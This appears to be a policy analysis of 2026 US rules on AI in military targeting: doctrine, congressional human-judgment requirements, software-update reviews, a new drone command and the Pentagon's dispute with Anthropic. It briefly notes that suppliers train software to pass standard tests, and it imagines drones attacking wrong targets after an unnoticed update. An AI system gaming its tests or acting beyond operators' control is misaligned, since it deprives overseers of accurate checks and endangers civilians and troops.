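US joint targeting doctrine sets out how commanders turn an aim, such as cutting off an enemy's fuel, into a list of targets, a choice of weapons and a strike. The Pentagon revised it in 2026. In June, Life.ru (2026), a news site that receives Russian state funding, summarised a Bloomberg report on the internal documents. According to this summary, AI will have a more important role in targeting. The headline states that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets, but the summary doesn't support that claim.

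A more important role could mean several things. Software might propose a target and wait for a decision. It might send a reconnaissance drone for a closer look before telling anyone. It might launch an armed drone towards the area and ask for permission to attack when the drone arrives, or it might let the drone attack unless somebody objects. Officials could describe any of these four arrangements as AI under human control, although only the last lets a machine attack without a person's approval.

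Automating the first steps of a strike could give an officer more time to decide whether to carry it out. If a mobile missile launcher drives away ten minutes after firing, an army that needs eight minutes to detect the launch and send a drone leaves the officer two minutes to decide. If software detects the launch and sends the drone immediately, the officer might have most of the ten minutes.

An attack that is already under way is harder to refuse than one that is only proposed. An officer who sees a proposed target on a screen can simply decline it. If an armed drone is already overhead with five minutes of battery left, declining means wasting the drone and perhaps explaining the decision to a superior, so the officer needs a reason not to attack rather than a reason to attack. Doctrine could reduce this pressure by allowing software to start searches by itself but requiring a new human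 decision before it sends a weapon, or at least before the weapon attacks.

Commanders may depart from joint doctrine when circumstances require it. Doctrine also doesn't make policy, so the revised text can't exempt a weapon from the directive's senior review. The text can still change what officers consider normal, because they learn doctrine at staff colleges and in exercises.

### What Congress might put into law

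Hegseth can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress, which is the best reason to put its main safeguards into law. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by doing so. But laws take longer to correct, which matters if Rounds is right about how quickly such rules go out of date.

Senators introduced several bills around the time of the memorandum. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) includes "unauthorized autonomous action" by a powerful AI model among the incidents it covers.

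On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomy to its 2027 defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces them mostly to a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts from another by Mark Kelly. The Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

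Its text would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a legal duty and attach conditions to it. The systems it covers would have to:

- let operators supervise them, and intervene or end an attack;
- include a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- give controllers enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

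Jamming makes several of these conditions hard to meet. Operators can't take manual control of a drone that has lost its link, so a strict reading would forbid the drones that armies most want for jammed areas. A looser reading would require manual control only while the link works.

Records of how an attack drone selected its target would be very useful to investigators, but the drone destroys any it hasn't transmitted, and it is hard to record how a neural network reached its output. A practical rule might require the drone to store or send its last image, the score it gave the target and its software version.

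An operator using equipment that meets all five conditions could still approve every target without reviewing it. NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't detail what human judgment would look like. Congress could require that operators have enough time and independent information for each decision, though the right amounts would differ between weapons.

An earlier draft, the Coons bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), would sort weapons by how much human judgment is needed to reduce risks to Pentagon personnel and civilians. The bill at least states a purpose for involving a person, as Davidovic wants policies to do, but that purpose will matter less as the software improves.

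Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) refers to people being able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force, but adds the qualifier "when appropriate given system design". A company that built a drone without a radio might argue that the design makes intervention inappropriate. The wording could therefore let a system's design weaken a safeguard that should constrain it.

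The committee's most useful idea may be a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If one unit's drone attacked a decoy, another unit with the same software could learn of it before its next mission. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* lists an alternative, a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Either would work only if people report their own mistakes.

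The Senate text would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate section, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential combat skills.

The House committee's bill is shorter. According to Liang, it tells the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the campaign group ARI urged both committees to go further and asked that service members hold "final decision-making authority" over the *use* of lethal autonomous weapons. This wording is also ambiguous, because a commander who launches a drone has made a final decision about using it, even if the drone then picks its own targets.

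None of the Senate's provisions had become law by early December. A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means the two chambers have negotiated a common version. It has sections on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, both of which outside experts had worried about losing. These sections would strengthen oversight of testing but wouldn't define human judgment.

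### Reviews that keep up with software

The Senate committee would also write the directive's senior review into law. Hegseth could not then abolish it by issuing a new directive, and it would survive a change of administration. But the review suits weapons that change slowly, and a law would make the review harder to redesign.

Suppose the Pentagon has 20 types of autonomous drone, each of which gets new software once a month. A senior review of every update would mean 240 reviews a year, or nearly one every working day. The officials would either delay updates or start approving them unread, like the overloaded drone operator described earlier. But if they reviewed each type only once, its drones would be running unreviewed software within a month.

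A sensible reform would put every drone update through a quick, standard set of tests and send the results to an office that neither built nor bought the drone. Senior officials would review the drone again only if it failed those tests or was given a new kind of target or a new environment. An independent tester, not the service that owns the drone, should judge whether a change is large enough to require that review.

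Approvals could also expire. If an approval lasted a year, officials would have to look at what the drone had done before renewing it. If an approval ran out in the middle of a war, it could be extended briefly, as long as somebody had to sign for the extension and tell Congress.

Companies will train their software to pass standard tests, so testers would need to keep some of the scenes secret and replace them regularly. Legal reviewers could also use the test results.

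The Senate bill might require checks earlier than the directive does. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Pentagon would need rules on testing and human oversight before it builds prototypes, as well as before formal development and fielding. Early checks can catch a bad design while it is still easy to change, but they could also slow the experiments engineers use to learn about unpredictable behaviour. Requiring a plan for testing the prototype would do less harm than requiring proof that it works.

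### One command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon has repeatedly reorganised its drone work. It set up an autonomous warfare group in late 2025. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), Hegseth created a single post in July 2026 to manage uncrewed systems, reporting directly to the top of the department. On 30 September, he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command.

*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth said no single type of drone wins wars and the real lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system built to adapt. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations", so that troops, engineers and companies can change a drone together and units near the front have more say over spending. A joint command could also reduce the duplicated software that Bondar and Mande complain about.

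Special Operations Command is a precedent. Congress created it in the 1980s, after a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and it can buy some of its own equipment. The Senate's defence bill proposes a similar command for drones, called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Liang writes that it would prepare forces, run joint training and develop doctrine, while other commands would use the drones in operations.

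Under the 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, Hegseth's planners must consult Congress by the end of December and nominate a four-star commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to reach its first working stage on 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The command might therefore begin work without any of the conditions on testing or human judgment that Congress could have imposed.

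A single headquarters could share lessons about faulty software quickly, but it may also judge its own work. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Senate's version would make the commander the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems and allow purchases of test equipment and prototypes. The commander, who has promised thousands of drones by October, would then run the tests that could delay them. The Pentagon's independent test office is supposed to guard against this, and Liang reports that the Senate would make that office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions.

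Separating drone specialists from everyone else also creates a safety risk. The soldiers most endangered by a drone that misidentifies its target are often infantry, who will belong to a different organisation. If the new command trains mostly its own crews, an infantry platoon may first encounter the command's drones in combat. Joint training would have to include infantry as well as drone crews.

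### Limits set by suppliers

An AI supplier may want to restrict uses that the government wants to allow. According to Liang, Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January 2026 requiring suppliers to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to remove its contract's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

In late February, both sides stated their positions publicly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable enough. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

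The Pentagon and the company said they wanted nearly the same policy on weapons for now, but they disagreed about who should have the power to change it. The Pentagon answers to an elected president and to Congress, and a company might not know enough about an operation to judge it. But the company knows how its model fails, and ordinary manufacturers often refuse to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe.

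When Anthropic held out, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions "unprecedented". Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the company could probably show that the government had retaliated against it for its public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law, giving more weight to the government's control over its AI supply during a war than to the company's financial losses. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether the model is reliable enough for a weapon.

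NSPM-11 is meant to prevent such disputes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says that troops must be able to rely on AI "when it matters most". The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may grant exceptions of up to a year.

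The phrase "prevent use of" could cover both a supplier that can switch off a weapon's software during a battle and one that says before signing a contract that its model shouldn't choose targets. The first is a danger to the troops using the weapon, but the second is not, because the Pentagon can buy another model.

The ban on unapproved changes would prevent a supplier from quietly sending a drone software that no one in the military had tested, but it could also delay an urgent correction. The flaw described earlier makes one drone in 500 attack the wrong object. If an army keeps launching 1,000 drones a day during a five-day approval, about ten more will attack the wrong object. The memorandum sets no time limit for approval. A contract could solve this by letting the supplier warn every unit at once and leaving the military to decide whether to stop flying.

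While restricting what suppliers can refuse, the government is also giving some of them a say in its priorities. Vincent reports that Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, and Elon Musk will help direct Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare.

### Which changes would catch a hidden fault?

If an update made a drone mistake snow-covered ambulances for supply trucks and nobody had noticed, the proposals would deal with the fault very differently.

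| Change | Effect on delay | Effect on the ambulance fault | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New directive, reviewed yearly | Shorter if it drops reviews | None unless it adds tests or officials study past incidents | Overdue |
| Definition that covers targeting software | Longer | Brings testing to software outside the drone | Proposed |
| Revised targeting doctrine | Less time from detection to attack | Depends on whether someone checks the video | Issued |
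| Senate rules on testing | Longer | Could reveal it, if testers fly in snow | Not law |
| Incident repository | Little change | Could reveal it after the first reports | Not law |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Shorter | Could warn every unit, if that becomes its job | Due in October 2027 |
| Government control over suppliers' changes | Can hold up corrections | Could stop the update, if someone tests it first | Presidential policy |

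The new command and the order to remove barriers to adoption mostly address delay. They would deliver the faulty drone sooner, which helps only if units also discover the fault sooner and can report it. The broader definition and the tests address unpredictability, but the drone will pass if nobody tests it on ambulances in snow. The incident repository is the only proposal designed to catch faults that nobody imagined, and it can help only after at least one bad attack or near miss.

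More places to test would shorten the wait for a range, so drones could enter service sooner and with fewer hidden faults. NSPM-11 calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and the December defence bill has sections on regional test hubs and on test and training corridors for small drones. But someone independent also has to examine the results, and according to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its test office's funding by two thirds.
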